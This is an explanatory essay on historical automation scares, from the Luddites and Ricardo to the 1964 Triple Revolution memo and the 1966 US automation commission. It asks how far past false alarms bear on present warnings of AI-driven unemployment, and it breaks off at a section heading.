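# Past automation scares and the credibility of present AI risk warnings

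## What is an automation scare, and which ones has history seen?

An automation scare is a period of widespread public warning that machines will soon cause lasting mass unemployment. Lists of these scares usually start with the English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s. Later scares came during the Depression of the 1930s, in the 1950s and 1960s as computers entered offices and factories, around 1980 with the microchip, and again in the 1990s. Many people lost trades and wages to machines in these years, but lasting mass unemployment has not followed so far.

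People now cite that record in arguments about artificial intelligence. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. According to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), anyone who forecasts mass unemployment from AI is forecasting something that has never happened. Whether this should count against the forecast depends partly on what people predicted in the past, when they expected it to happen, and what happened next.

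### The terms

Displacement is the loss of particular jobs to machines. It can go on for decades while total employment grows. According to The Economist, the share of workers moving between industries or occupations in the mid-twentieth century was at times more than twice what it is today. Yet many people remember those years for their rising wages. General unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to machines, above all a fall in aggregate demand, meaning total spending on goods and services. Technological unemployment is the narrower case in which machines replace labour faster than new work appears. Much of the confusion about automation comes from people who treat displacement as a sign of coming mass unemployment, or who deny that anyone was hurt because overall employment is healthy.

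A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen in the stated time, even though no precaution prevented it. A miss is a harmful event that comes without warning or after people dismiss the warning. An averted harm is a harmful event that people prevent by acting on a warning.

In forecasting, a base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and a reference class is the set of past cases chosen as comparable to a new one. For automation scares, the base rate depends heavily on which class is chosen. If the class is new machines that threatened one particular trade, the trade was ruined more than once. If it is warnings of permanent joblessness across the whole economy, the base rate of such warnings coming true is zero so far, out of a handful of cases.

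A warning can go unrealised in five ways:

- It was false. The deadline passed, the event did not happen, and no precaution explains why.
- It was early. The event came, but after the deadline. On the day the deadline passes, an early warning looks exactly like a false one.
- People averted the harm. Showing this means arguing about what would have happened otherwise, so the claim is easy to make and hard to check.
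- Its date has not come yet.
- It came true only for some groups or places, so that a trade or a town suffered what the forecaster expected for the whole country.

Most warnings make several claims, so one warning can fall into more than one of these categories. A warning with no date is harder to classify, since its author can always say the predicted change is still coming.

### Luddites, Ricardo and the weavers

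The worry that machines will cause unemployment is older than the Luddites. In 1772 the writer Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see sawmills and similar machines, because they would "exclude the labour of thousands of the human race". The economist Sir James Steuart had argued in 1767 that machines would cause only temporary unemployment, and only where they were introduced very suddenly.

Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites broke textile machinery in the English Midlands and North. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, the economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) think the popular view of the Luddites as the first people to fear that machines would abolish work is greatly exaggerated. In Nottingham, where the riots began, workers cared more about low wages and working practices than about mechanisation itself. In Lancashire the machines were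 a convenient target in a dispute between industrialists and their employees. Only the well-organised Yorkshire wool croppers clearly set out to slow the machines down. Working-class leaders of the time also complained about long hours in the factories, which suggests they did not expect work to disappear.

The Economist adds that riots were less frequent in England in the early 1800s than later in the century, when real wages were growing strongly. But the frequency of riots is little evidence of why the Yorkshire croppers acted as they did. In the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, farm labourers smashed threshing machines, but Mokyr and colleagues report that the rioters aimed as much at cheap Irish migrant labour as at the machines. They also count the riots among the few cases where political action did slow mechanisation, which makes them the closest example of an averted harm in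 this early history.

The rioters made no dated forecast that can be checked, but the economist David Ricardo did make an argument. In a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, he wrote that he had once thought machinery good for every class but now thought it "often very injurious" to labourers.

In Ricardo's example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays for labour. In a year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, and he keeps £2,000 as profit. The next year he has half of them build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After he takes his usual £2,000 out of the goods, £5,500 is left to pay for labour. His capital is still £20,000 and his profit is unchanged, so he has no reason to mind, but the workers whom the missing £7,500 used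 to support are out of a job.

Ricardo concluded that the workers' fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error". To make the principle clear, he had assumed that a new machine appears suddenly and that employers adopt it widely. In reality, he wrote, discoveries are gradual, and they mostly affect how new savings are invested, without drawing money away from existing wages. Cheaper goods would also let capitalists save more and so eventually hire more. He opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. His chapter explains how machines could make workers redundant but doesn't claim that they were about to, so people who cite it as a failed prophecy have misread it.

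The fear that machines would reduce employment across the whole economy did not come true. The number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, according to The Economist, and unemployment generally stayed modest. The modest unemployment is stronger evidence than the rise in jobs, because the population was also growing fast.

Handloom weavers and frame knitters, who worked at home or in small workshops, fared much worse. Factories wiped out their trades quite rapidly after 1815. While factory wages rose, the real incomes of most domestic workers and independent artisans fell. Mokyr and colleagues call the transition largely a one-generation affair. The weavers' children could work in the cotton mills or train as engineers and telegraph operators, and after 1840 emigration to North America became a real option. These opportunities did little for the weavers themselves,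 and those who feared in 1812 that machines would impoverish them were right.

How much ordinary workers in general suffered is still disputed. Real wages barely moved between 1790 and 1840, a period historians call Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the Manchester slums of the 1840s. One estimate cited by Mokyr and colleagues puts wages in the mid-1850s less than 30 percent above their level in the 1780s, and another historian argues that workers had to do longer and more dangerous work to get even that increase. An Economist article takes a more favorable view, arguing that wages grew no more slowly than in the previous half-century and blaming war and tariffs on imported grain, which raised food prices. The two accounts disagree more about the cause than about the wages. By many estimates, pay took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

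By the late nineteenth century, living standards were visibly rising and the "machinery question" had largely dropped out of mainstream economics. In 1896 the economist Arthur Hadley responded to the complaint that machines displace labour. He pointed out that employment had grown most in the industries where machinery had improved most.

### Keynes and the Depression

John Maynard Keynes did much to popularise the phrase "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He described it as a new disease, in which we find ways to economise on labour faster than we find new uses for it. In the next paragraph he called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", though later writers often quote him as a pessimist about jobs.

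Keynes was forecasting a hundred years ahead, to 2030. He expected the standard of living in progressive countries to be four to eight times higher, and he thought a fifteen-hour week might serve to share out the little work still needed. The forecast is still open, but the fifteen-hour week, which comes to fewer than 800 hours a year, looks unlikely. In the rich western economies, annual hours per worker fell from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998, according to figures that Mokyr and colleagues quote. The average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has dropped by only about 75 more since 2000. The economist Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, already judges the prediction far off the mark. But the fifteen-hour week was a promise of leisure, so it makes little sense to count it among the false alarms about unemployment.

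Others did raise an alarm during the Depression. Ewan Clague, later the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics, wrote in 1935 that machines were displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. He expected the surplus of older workers to disappear eventually through "age and death". Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, answered in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines" and blamed the price system for failing to create new jobs.

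The loudest warnings came from the Technocrats, a movement of engineers around Howard Scott that wanted to replace money with energy certificates. Their clubs had perhaps a quarter of a million members in early 1933, according to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*. The Technocrats Magazine (1933), a popular publication about the movement, carried a forecast that 30 million Americans might be out of work that year. Time's *Technocrats* put the jobless at 12 to 14 million, and American unemployment that winter was at least 25 percent, so 30 million would have been more than half the labour force. Nothing close to this happened. It is the clearest false alarm of all the warnings before the 1960s, because the forecast gave both a number and a date.

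The Technocrats also told Time, more carefully, that if factories returned to their 1929 output, half the unemployed would still have no job, because each worker now produced more. The arithmetic may be sound, but it implies permanent unemployment only if output never rises above its 1929 level, and they gave no good reason to expect that.

The 1930s are a difficult case, because the mass unemployment was real and people disagreed about its cause. American unemployment almost disappeared during the Second World War, when government spending soared, even though the tractors and automatic machines were still there. That favours Lonigan over Clague, insofar as she denied that machines were to blame.

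### Wiener and the hearings of 1955

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on control devices during the Second World War and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the American car workers' union, about the social consequences of automatic machinery (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, 1949). A year later he raised the subject publicly in his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. *AI panics*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reprints long extracts from the book.

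Wiener argued that the older industrial revolution had replaced muscle and that the new one would replace low-level judgment, in offices as much as in factories. He considered an automatic machine the economic equivalent of a slave, and reasoned that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the thirties "seem a pleasant joke". He roughly estimated that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established, short of a war or political upheaval, but said he was no expert on the economics.

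Business audiences had begun to take him seriously. In about 1950, Time's *Come the Revolution* reported on a managers' dinner in Manhattan where Luther Gulick of the Institute of Public Administration estimated that intelligent machines would replace some 7.5 million workers within ten years. Gulick was estimating displacement, which would not have implied mass unemployment even if he had been exactly right.

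Wiener's forecast of a depression, due between 1960 and 1970, was false. Near the end of that period American unemployment dropped to 3.4 percent, which The American Interest, a magazine of politics and ideas, attributes to the Vietnam War. His technical forecast was too early. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, thinks Wiener badly underestimated how hard it is to make machines recognise patterns and control complicated movements. Industrial robots did come, and automation began to take a heavy toll on American industry after the recession of 1973–74. By then, according to The American Interest, the debate was over and hardly anyone was watching. The technical forecast therefore failed as a warning too, because people heard it loudly ten or twenty years too soon and had no warning when automation arrived.

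The warning also came true for some workers, around the time predicted. From the 1960s on, automation put over a million people in factories out of work, and 160,000 of them belonged to Reuther's union, according to an account quoted in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*. The same essay finds no comparable rise in overall unemployment.

Congress held a much calmer inquiry in 1955. A subcommittee under Representative Wright Patman heard from industrialists, union presidents, engineers and officials over nine days of hearings, and reported in the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955). No witness opposed automation. The members expected it to directly affect only a small, though conspicuous, part of the labour force, and they listed salesmen, shipping clerks and people in finance among those it would largely spare. Wiener had said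 roughly the opposite about white-collar work.

They were less complacent about displacement. They thought a middle-aged worker whose skill a machine made worthless overnight was owed retraining or help to move. They also worried about pockets of local unemployment, such as Altoona, Pennsylvania, where the railways' switch to diesel had partly caused persistent joblessness. The threat of a shortage of scientists and skilled labour disturbed them most. They saw no need for broad new legislation, and mainly recommended keeping the economy prosperous so that people who lost one job could find another.

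Much of this has held up, including the caveat that the country had high employment at the time and that a recession could make adjustment far more painful. It is hard to call the 1955 hearings a scare. The scare came after the recession of 1958, when unemployment stayed high. In 1964 a group of intellectuals sent President Johnson the Triple Revolution memo, and a national commission replied to it in 1966.

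### The microchip and *The End of Work*

From about 1978, the microprocessor, a computer's central processing unit on a single chip, set off another automation scare. In Britain, the BBC broadcast the documentary *Now the Chips Are Down* in 1978, and the union leader Clive Jenkins published *The Collapse of Work* with Barrie Sherman in 1979. In the United States, Liberman and a colleague, Steve Levinson, repeated Wiener's worry in a 1981 *Scientific American* article on speech recognition, as Liberman recalls in the Language Log post.

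Unemployment did then rise, to 10.8 percent in the United States at the end of 1982. But this was during a deep recession, and the rate was back near 5 percent by the end of the decade, when far more chips were in use. The American Interest cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the personal computer created 16 million net new jobs over four decades, mostly outside the technology industry. That estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe what the economy would have been like without the computer. According to the same article, wage gains after the mid-1970s went disproportionately to people at the top and bottom of the income and skill distribution, while people in the middle, whose jobs were easier to automate, did badly.

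The timing is typical. Mokyr and colleagues point out that worries about technology have often surfaced when growth was slowing. If people blame machines mainly when jobs are already scarce for other reasons, a scare is weak evidence about the machines' effect on jobs. The 1955 hearings, held during a boom, are an exception, as is the next wave, which came while the American economy was growing.

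In 1995 the American writer Jeremy Rifkin published *The End of Work*, in which he compared the spread of technology through the labour market to a deadly epidemic. He cited with approval a union leader's prediction that within thirty years as little as 2 percent of the world's existing labour force would be needed to produce all the goods that people demand. Those thirty years ended in 2025. In May 2026 The Economist reported that the share of working-age people with a job across the OECD kept breaking records, and that unemployment there was just 5 percent. The prediction covered only goods, not services, but it was still wrong, because farming alone employs far more than 2 percent of the world's workers. Rifkin's warning was a false alarm, and unlike the forecast in Keynes's essay, its deadline has passed.

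### Where the new work came from

Ricardo's chapter illustrates how cheaper goods can save or destroy jobs in a trade. Suppose better machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people buy only twice as many at the lower price. Half the stocking makers would lose their jobs, whereas none would if people bought four times as many. According to the Technocrats' own statistics, American steelmakers produced 11 million tons with 600 million hours of labour in 1900, and 58 million tons with 770 million hours in 1929. Each ton took about a quarter as much labour as before, but the industry used more labour overall because demand for steel had grown so much.

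Even when people want no more of a cheaper product, such as stockings, they can spend the savings on something else. People whose incomes rise with productivity also spend more on everything, including things that machines do not make. Economists call the belief that there is a fixed amount of work the lump of labour fallacy. New machines also create jobs for mechanics and supervisors, and larger firms need more accountants. The 1955 subcommittee thought that the biggest offset to lost factory jobs came from the television repairmen, garage mechanics and salesmen who sold and repaired what the automated plants produced.

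Nothing guarantees that this will happen fast enough. In the past, it helped that machines spread slowly. The modern tractor appeared in America at the start of the twentieth century and took generations to shrink the farm workforce. The Economist relies on research by the economist Robert Gordon, who found that income per person in the world's leading economy has never grown by more than about 2.5 percent a year since 1300. The reassurance rests on that experience, which would not cover a technology that spread much faster, just as it did not cover Ricardo's example of a suddenly introduced machine.

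Some of the new work had not existed before, or had been too rare to have a name. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) provides the best estimate of how much. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of about 35,000 job titles to classify what people write on their forms, and it adds a title when enough people start to use it. The economists compared successive editions of the index and excluded titles that were only reworded. "Airplane designer" was added in 1950 and "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000. They found that roughly 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production jobs.

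The figure counts job titles, and a new title can be a speciality within an old occupation. "Technician, fingernail" joined the index in 2000, for example, but people had polished nails before that. The figure therefore does not show that six in ten Americans work in occupations unknown in 1940. The Bureau also does not record how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues had to assume that if half the titles in an occupation are new, half its workers hold new titles. When they tested this on the 1940 census, for which the written answers survive, the share of workers in new titles rose with the share of new titles, though less than one for one.

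The same study gives some reason for caution about relying on the past. The economists matched the text of American patents since 1920 to occupations, and separated inventions that take over workers' tasks from inventions that extend what an occupation can offer. New job titles appeared where the extending inventions clustered. Inventions that took over tasks produced no new titles and reduced employment in the occupations they affected. Since 1980 their negative effect on demand for labour appears to have grown, while the positive effect of extending inventions has not, though Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too coarse to settle this. The change in where new work appears is clearer. Between 1940 and 1980 much of it was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then it has gone mainly to well-paid professionals and, for people without a degree, largely to low-paid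 personal and health services.

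## What did the Triple Revolution memo of 1964 predict?

The Triple Revolution was a memorandum on automation, nuclear weapons and civil rights that a group of American intellectuals and activists sent to President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964. It claimed that computers were steadily reducing the need for human labour, and that the government should therefore guarantee everyone an income, whether or not they worked (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964).

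### The signers and the White House

Three men prepared the memo's text, according to *The Triple Revolution*, a notice in the left-wing magazine *Dissent*. Two of the magazine's editors had signed the memo. W. H. Ferry was vice-president of the Fund for the Republic, which ran a research centre in Santa Barbara, California. Gerard Piel published *Scientific American*, and Robert Theobald was a consulting economist who had recently argued for a guaranteed income in his book *Free Men and Free Markets*.

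The covering letter has 26 names under it, and the printed pamphlet lists 34. They include the chemist and Nobel peace laureate Linus Pauling, Michael Harrington, who wrote *The Other America* about poverty, and Bayard Rustin, who organised the March on Washington. Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin of Students for a Democratic Society also signed, as did James Boggs, who worked in a Detroit car plant. Only a handful were economists. The most eminent of these, Gunnar Myrdal of Sweden, noted that he was in broad agreement, "though not entirely so", but did not explain where he differed.

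In the letter of 22 March, the signers praised Johnson's War on Poverty and his plans for commissions on automation and economic dislocation, but wrote that such tactics "seem bound to fall short". They also sent the memo to the party leaders in both houses of Congress and to the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz.

Lee White, an assistant special counsel, replied for the president on 6 April. He listed much the same measures that the signers had just called inadequate: the War on Poverty, a committee on the economic effects of changes in defence spending, and a request to Congress for a commission on technological change. He promised the memo "thoughtful consideration" but gave no opinion on its argument. The resulting commission rejected the memo's thesis in 1966.

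### The argument

The memo is mostly about cybernation, the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, and says little about the other two revolutions, in weapons and in human rights. The committee believed cybernation could raise output almost without limit while using less and less labour.

Until then, most people had received their share of the economy's output by holding a job. A worker displaced by a machine loses that share and has to live on relief or unemployment insurance, which buys very little. The goods the worker would have bought go unmade, so other workers lose their jobs and buy less too. The country ends up with idle factories while people need what those factories could make. The committee concluded that the link between jobs and income had become "the main brake" on production, and that the country should pay people an income as a right.

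Most economists of the time would have objected to the third step, arguing that Americans wanted more schools, roads, houses and clean water, so the government could raise aggregate demand until everyone had work again. The committee agreed that these needs existed and that cybernation would make it easier to pay for them. But it thought the economic system had no adequate way of turning those needs into spending. Administrations had proposed measures to spread income and reduce unemployment, and Congress had blocked most of them.

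The committee also thought that the amount of new demand required was becoming unmanageable. It estimated that national output had to rise by $30 billion a year to stop unemployment from growing, and by another $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. It didn't explain how it reached the first figure, but simple arithmetic comes close to it. If output per hour rises by 3.5 percent a year, spending has to rise by 3.5 percent to keep the same people employed. Wirtz said in a television interview that summer that the workforce was also growing by 1.25 to 1.5 million people a year, which is about 2 percent of the 69 million jobs there were. Together that makes 5.5 percent, or somewhat over $30 billion in an economy of a little more than $600 billion. This arithmetic doesn't show that an economy cannot grow by 5.5 percent a year. The committee inferred that from the previous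 few years, when demand had not grown fast enough to use all the available workers and factories.

The memo's other two revolutions, in weaponry and human rights, also bore on employment. Military and space spending absorbed 10 percent of national output and employed some 6 to 8 million people directly and at least as many indirectly. If nuclear weapons had made war futile, the case for this spending would weaken, and Johnson had already ordered some cuts. Black Americans were demanding jobs while, according to the committee, jobs were disappearing for white workers too. The memo called promises of jobs a "cruel and dangerous hoax" on everyone whose age or poor schooling made them vulnerable to automation.

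"The Triple Revolution" gives two explanations of unemployment. One is a shortage of demand, and the other, which the committee called the underlying cause, is that machines were gaining abilities faster than many people could keep up with. The remedies differ, since more spending helps if employers lack customers and more schooling helps if workers lack skills. The committee never separated the two explanations, and its critics tended to accept one and reject the other.

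### The evidence

The committee cited productivity growth as evidence that something new had started. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year in 1961, 1962 and 1963, faster than both the historical and the postwar average. The committee dated the first visible upsurge of cybernation to 1960, so its statistical case for a break with the past rested on three years. It added that a durable machine might now cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced, but did not say how common such low costs were.

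Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent during the 1960s. It was about 15 percent among teenagers and 30 percent among Black teenagers, and Black workers of every age and level of education were regularly more than twice as likely as white workers to be unemployed. The committee argued that the official count of 4 million missed people who had given up looking, and estimated that more than 8 million people without work wanted a job. In 1962, nearly 4 percent of the labour force wanted full-time work but found only part-time jobs.

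The complaint about the official count is fair, and the falling share of people in the labour force gave it some support. But *The Triple Revolution* also claimed that the number of people who drop out for good "increases continuously", and that a steady official unemployment rate was therefore misleading. Without a separate measure of discouraged workers, no official figure could count against this theory.

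The committee credited "private industry through its own efforts" with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. Well over half of the 4.3 million were in the public sector, mainly in teaching. The committee did not explain how it chose which of the remaining jobs to credit to industry's own efforts, though it presumably excluded those that depended on government orders. The period also includes the 1958 recession, so it is a poor guide to how many jobs industry creates in normal years.

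The memo's evidence for a new and permanent underclass is weaker. About 38 million Americans were poor, and the poorest fifth received 4.7 percent of all income in 1963, compared with 4.9 percent in 1944. These figures show that poverty had persisted through twenty years of growth, but not that cybernation caused it, because the poorest fifth's share had been almost as low long before 1960.

"The Triple Revolution" also quoted Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz, who had said that the new machines had, on average, the skills of a high school graduate. His department expected as many as 30 percent of students to drop out of high school. Wirtz had warned that the division between skilled and unskilled workers threatened to create a "human slag heap".

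### The predictions

The committee declined to forecast "the exact pace or the full sweep" of cybernation. The memo has no target year and does not forecast the unemployment rate, which makes it harder to check than the Technocrats' figure of 30 million unemployed in 1933. It does make several testable predictions, some of them conditional on other events.

| Prediction | Condition | When |
|---|---|---|
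| Output per hour will rise faster than it has so far | None | "From now on" |
| Creating enough extra demand will become more difficult | None | "Each year" |
| Black unemployment "cannot be expected to drop substantially" | None | No date |
| Events will force public measures far more radical than any yet proposed | None | "In the very near future" |
| "No significant job creation" in the private sector | Cybernation proves particularly effective in certain service industries | "In coming years" |
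| "Unprecedented economic and social disorder" | The country does not adopt policies like the committee's | No date |
| Unemployment several times higher | Military and space spending stops absorbing 10 percent of output | No date |
| The norm will be no job at all, or socially useful work outside ordinary production | None | Sooner than "three or four generations" |

The committee acknowledged that private employers were still hiring in services, but expected this to end because "many authorities" thought that cybernation would soon work especially well in some service industries, where it had only just begun. The prediction about private jobs therefore depends on those authorities being right about services.

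People who predict disorder unless the government acts can normally say later that government action averted it. The memo's signers largely gave up that defence, because they told Johnson in advance that the War on Poverty and his other measures would not be enough.

Some of the boldest forecasts associated with the memo are not in it. About a year later, the philosopher Robert L. Cunningham summarised its thesis in the conservative journal Modern Age and included the idea that perhaps 10 percent of the population would soon be able to produce everything the nation needed, but the memo contains no such figure. Theobald, who had helped to prepare the memo, was more absolute in his own essay, excerpted in The Nation's *This Week in 'Nation' History*. He wrote that unemployment must be expected to rise, and that "no conceivable rate of economic growth" would prevent it.

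### The proposals and the dissent within the committee

The memo's main proposal was an unconditional right to an adequate income for every individual and family, replacing the patchwork of unemployment insurance and relief. The committee did not say how large this income should be. It expected people who no longer needed to work for a living to turn to teaching, learning and other activities that had never paid well.

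"The Triple Revolution" proposed a long programme of public spending for the transition, including training an additional 100,000 teachers a year, building 700,000 to 1 million low-cost homes a year, and investing in urban transport and in power stations in depressed coal districts. It also called for an excess profits tax and for unions to organise the unemployed. Public works were to get at least $2 billion a year, and the committee expected each billion to create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs. At $2 billion, that comes to 300,000 to 400,000 jobs, at most one for every twenty of the 8 million people the committee thought wanted work. The committee wrote that it would be deceptive to present such spending as likely to bring full employment.

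"The Triple Revolution" called for democratically controlled planning agencies at every level of government to direct the shift to cybernation. The committee rejected suggestions to slow technology down and wanted the agencies to encourage cybernation, but it also wanted the government to use its licensing power to regulate the "speed and direction" of cybernation and so limit hardship. It did not say what should happen when the two aims conflicted.

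Theobald and Boggs disagreed with the transition programme in a footnote. They thought machines would take most of the new conventional jobs as they appeared, so programmes to create such jobs belonged to the old economy of scarcity. They expected people to move instead into new kinds of "work" and "leisure". If they were right, building a new dam would create few jobs because machines would move most of the earth, and only the guaranteed income would help. The majority never explained why automation would spare public works when they thought it was destroying jobs everywhere else.

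### The reception in 1964

By Cunningham's count in Modern Age, more than 500 newspapers and magazines discussed the memo within about a year. Most of the editorials he cites attacked the guaranteed income but did not challenge the economics. The New York Herald Tribune ran the headline "Just Roll Around Heaven All Day", and another paper ran "All Pay And No Work". Ferry complained that readers thought the committee were advocating a life of beer and television on government cheques. The memo's passages about teaching and learning answer this, but only with a hope about how people would spend their time.

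Cunningham thought a guaranteed income might be a sensible way to help poor people who could not work. The economist Milton Friedman had already proposed something similar, a negative income tax that would pay cash to anyone whose income fell below a set level. But Cunningham rejected the memo's diagnosis. Even if cybernation raised the average family's income from $7,000 to $50,000 a year, he wrote, people would still want more than they had, so goods would still be scarce and there would still be work worth paying for.

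This objection works against the committee's talk of an "economy of abundance", but not against the committee's mechanism, in which people still want goods but have no wages to buy them with.

He then imagined 50 million robots coming out of the ground and working for nothing. Goods would become much cheaper, everyone still employed would be better off, and displaced workers would have to find jobs providing the many things that robots did not supply. He admitted that this would be a "monstrous task of job reallocation", but saw no reason for the unemployment to be permanent. He also ridiculed the idea that machines "absorb" income, since the income from a machine goes to the people who build or own it, and they spend it. The committee would presumably reply that many displaced workers could not learn the remaining jobs, but it did not estimate how many.

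Automation was also expensive. Cunningham quoted the economist Yale Brozen, who estimated that automating American manufacturing as fully as possible would cost $2.5 trillion, when manufacturers were spending about $15 billion a year on all new plant and equipment. At the rate of modernisation at the time, it would take two centuries. This is hard to reconcile with machines that cost a third of a worker's yearly wages, unless such machines were rare.

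West Germany was perhaps Cunningham's best evidence. Productivity there had risen faster than in the United States, and millions of refugees and farm workers had joined the labour force, yet there were six vacancies for every unemployed person. Employers were so short of workers that they recruited unskilled Turks who spoke no German. The memo does not discuss West Germany, though its signers admired European planning institutions and might have credited them. The journalist Cunningham quoted concluded that America needed more aggregate demand, but Cunningham blamed minimum wages and union pay rates.

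LIFE (1964) ran an editorial in August that dismissed the memo's plan as "instant socialism" but took its forecast fairly seriously. It reported that experts could not agree whether machines were already adding 4,000 or 40,000 people a week to the unemployed. If machines did take over the work, the editors wanted workers to own shares in them and live on the dividends, much as the Homestead Acts had given out land. This proposal accepts most of the committee's reasoning and changes only the source of people's income. The memo's nearest equivalent to share ownership is a proposal that unions get a say in how their pension funds invest.

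Johnson's administration did not share the conclusion the committee had drawn from Wirtz's speeches. In National Educational Television's *A Conversation with Willard Wirtz*, recorded in the summer of 1964, he called the idea of a race between people and machines nonsense. He said computers would win a race for a fixed number of jobs, because they work for less than a living wage. But he said the number was not fixed, and there were over 1.5 million more jobs than a year earlier. The problem, in his view, was that people who lost their jobs often lacked the skills for the new ones or lived in the wrong place. Wirtz wanted retraining, at least two more years of free education, and enough spending on schools, hospitals and transport to create a labour shortage. He conceded that retraining was a delusion if there was no job at the end of it. He accepted the committee's account of skills but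 rejected its claim that jobs were running out.

Some on the left thought the committee had been too timid. In *Beyond Automation*, an essay in the Marxist magazine Monthly Review, Crowley and Crowley (1964) agreed with the committee's analysis and concluded that cybernation was abolishing the working class, an awkward conclusion for Marxists. They opposed attempts to save or create jobs and wrote, "It is not jobs that are needed for the transition, but income." This was close to the Theobald and Boggs footnote. But they expected any planning agency to serve the capitalist class, and they doubted that a guaranteed income would by itself threaten capitalism. The committee's only answer was that the agencies would be under democratic control.

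The criticism most relevant to the predictions came in 1965 from another part of the left. The journalist Nat Hentoff had endorsed Theobald's income plan, and a contributor to Partisan Review's *New Radicalism* replied that unemployment was a political failure unrelated to abundance. A government that wanted full employment could have it at any rate of growth, even zero. The contributor also thought that services were harder to automate than manufacturing. Because the economy was moving towards services, a guaranteed income would raise spending faster than output, and the resulting inflation would make the poor poor again. The committee had expected cybernation to do particularly well in services, and its forecast about private jobs depended on this.

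## What did the US automation commission conclude in 1966?

In its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress concluded that many people had lost particular jobs to machines, but that machines had not caused the high unemployment of the previous decade. It blamed the government for letting total spending in the economy grow too slowly. The commission rejected the idea, central to the Triple Revolution memo, that jobs were running out, but it recommended some of the memo's remedies.

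### The mandate and the members

American unemployment was about 3 percent when the Korean War ended in 1953. It then rose gradually, and at the peak of each boom it was higher than at the previous peak. By 1963 senators of both parties wanted an official inquiry, but their bills, printed in the U.S. Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), proposed different ones. Jacob Javits of New York proposed a commission to study what automation would do to jobs over the next ten years, while Philip Hart of Michigan wanted one to find ways of using new technology to meet community needs. The law President Johnson signed in August 1964 gave the commission both tasks and a year to complete them.

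Howard Bowen, an economist and president of the University of Iowa, chaired the fourteen-member commission. The other academics were the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and a professor of labour law. Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union, whom Norbert Wiener had warned about automation in 1949, was one of three union leaders. Whitney Young, who ran the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, was also a member. Thomas Watson of IBM joined halfway through, after another member died, and dissociated himself from every recommendation that involved computers because his company sold them.

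Bell took a side while the commission was still meeting, arguing in The New York Review of Books in 1965 that the Triple Revolution committee had confused changes in particular industries with changes in the whole economy. The economist Wassily Leontief, who reviewed the finished report in the same magazine in December 1966, thought the government had wanted the commission "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

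Congress asked about displacement in the next ten years, and the commission did not try to look further ahead. It could therefore contradict the memo about the near future, but it did not address what might happen over "three or four generations", the memo's upper estimate of the time before most people would have no conventional job.

Unemployment also fell while the commission was working, from 5.1 percent when Congress passed the law to 4.0 percent when the members finished writing.

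### Too little demand, or the wrong workers?

Economists and officials had been arguing about the cause of unemployment since the recession of 1960–61. William McChesney Martin, chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought much of it was structural, meaning that the unemployed had the wrong skills or lived in the wrong places. According to TIME's *The Economy*, he warned that trying to cure this with massive spending would cause inflation. Walter Heller, who chaired President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, blamed inadequate demand.

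Heller's council made its fullest case to senators in October 1963, in his *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower*. It argued that as incomes grew in a recovery, tax revenue grew faster than government spending, which drained purchasing power before the country reached full employment. A large tax cut would therefore bring unemployment down to 4 percent, and people in the groups and areas with the highest unemployment would gain most. The council did not oppose retraining, but thought it could achieve little until there were enough jobs.

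Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University, was the best-known opponent of this view. He later gave his account of the dispute in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (1979). He argued that the decline of farming and the growth of education, health care and research had "twisted" the demand for labour away from people with little schooling and towards people with a lot, and that workers were adapting too slowly. He pointed to unemployment rates rising among the less educated and falling among the better educated. He accepted that taxes were holding back demand, but expected employers to run short of skilled workers, and prices to rise, before unemployment got as low as 4 percent.

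A staff study for Congress's Joint Economic Committee had tried to test the structural view in 1961. It used data from 1948 to 1957 to predict later unemployment rates in the occupations and industries most exposed to technology, and found that most were doing better than predicted. Other economists treated this as a refutation. Killingsworth called the hypothesis it tested a hoax because it included a claim nobody on his side had made, that demand had been adequate since 1957. He was right to object to that claim's inclusion. But if machines had been hurting factory workers unusually badly, their unemployment should have risen unusually fast compared with everyone else's, and the study found that it had not. Killingsworth replied that broad occupational categories are a poor guide to who is structurally unemployed.

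### The commission's arithmetic

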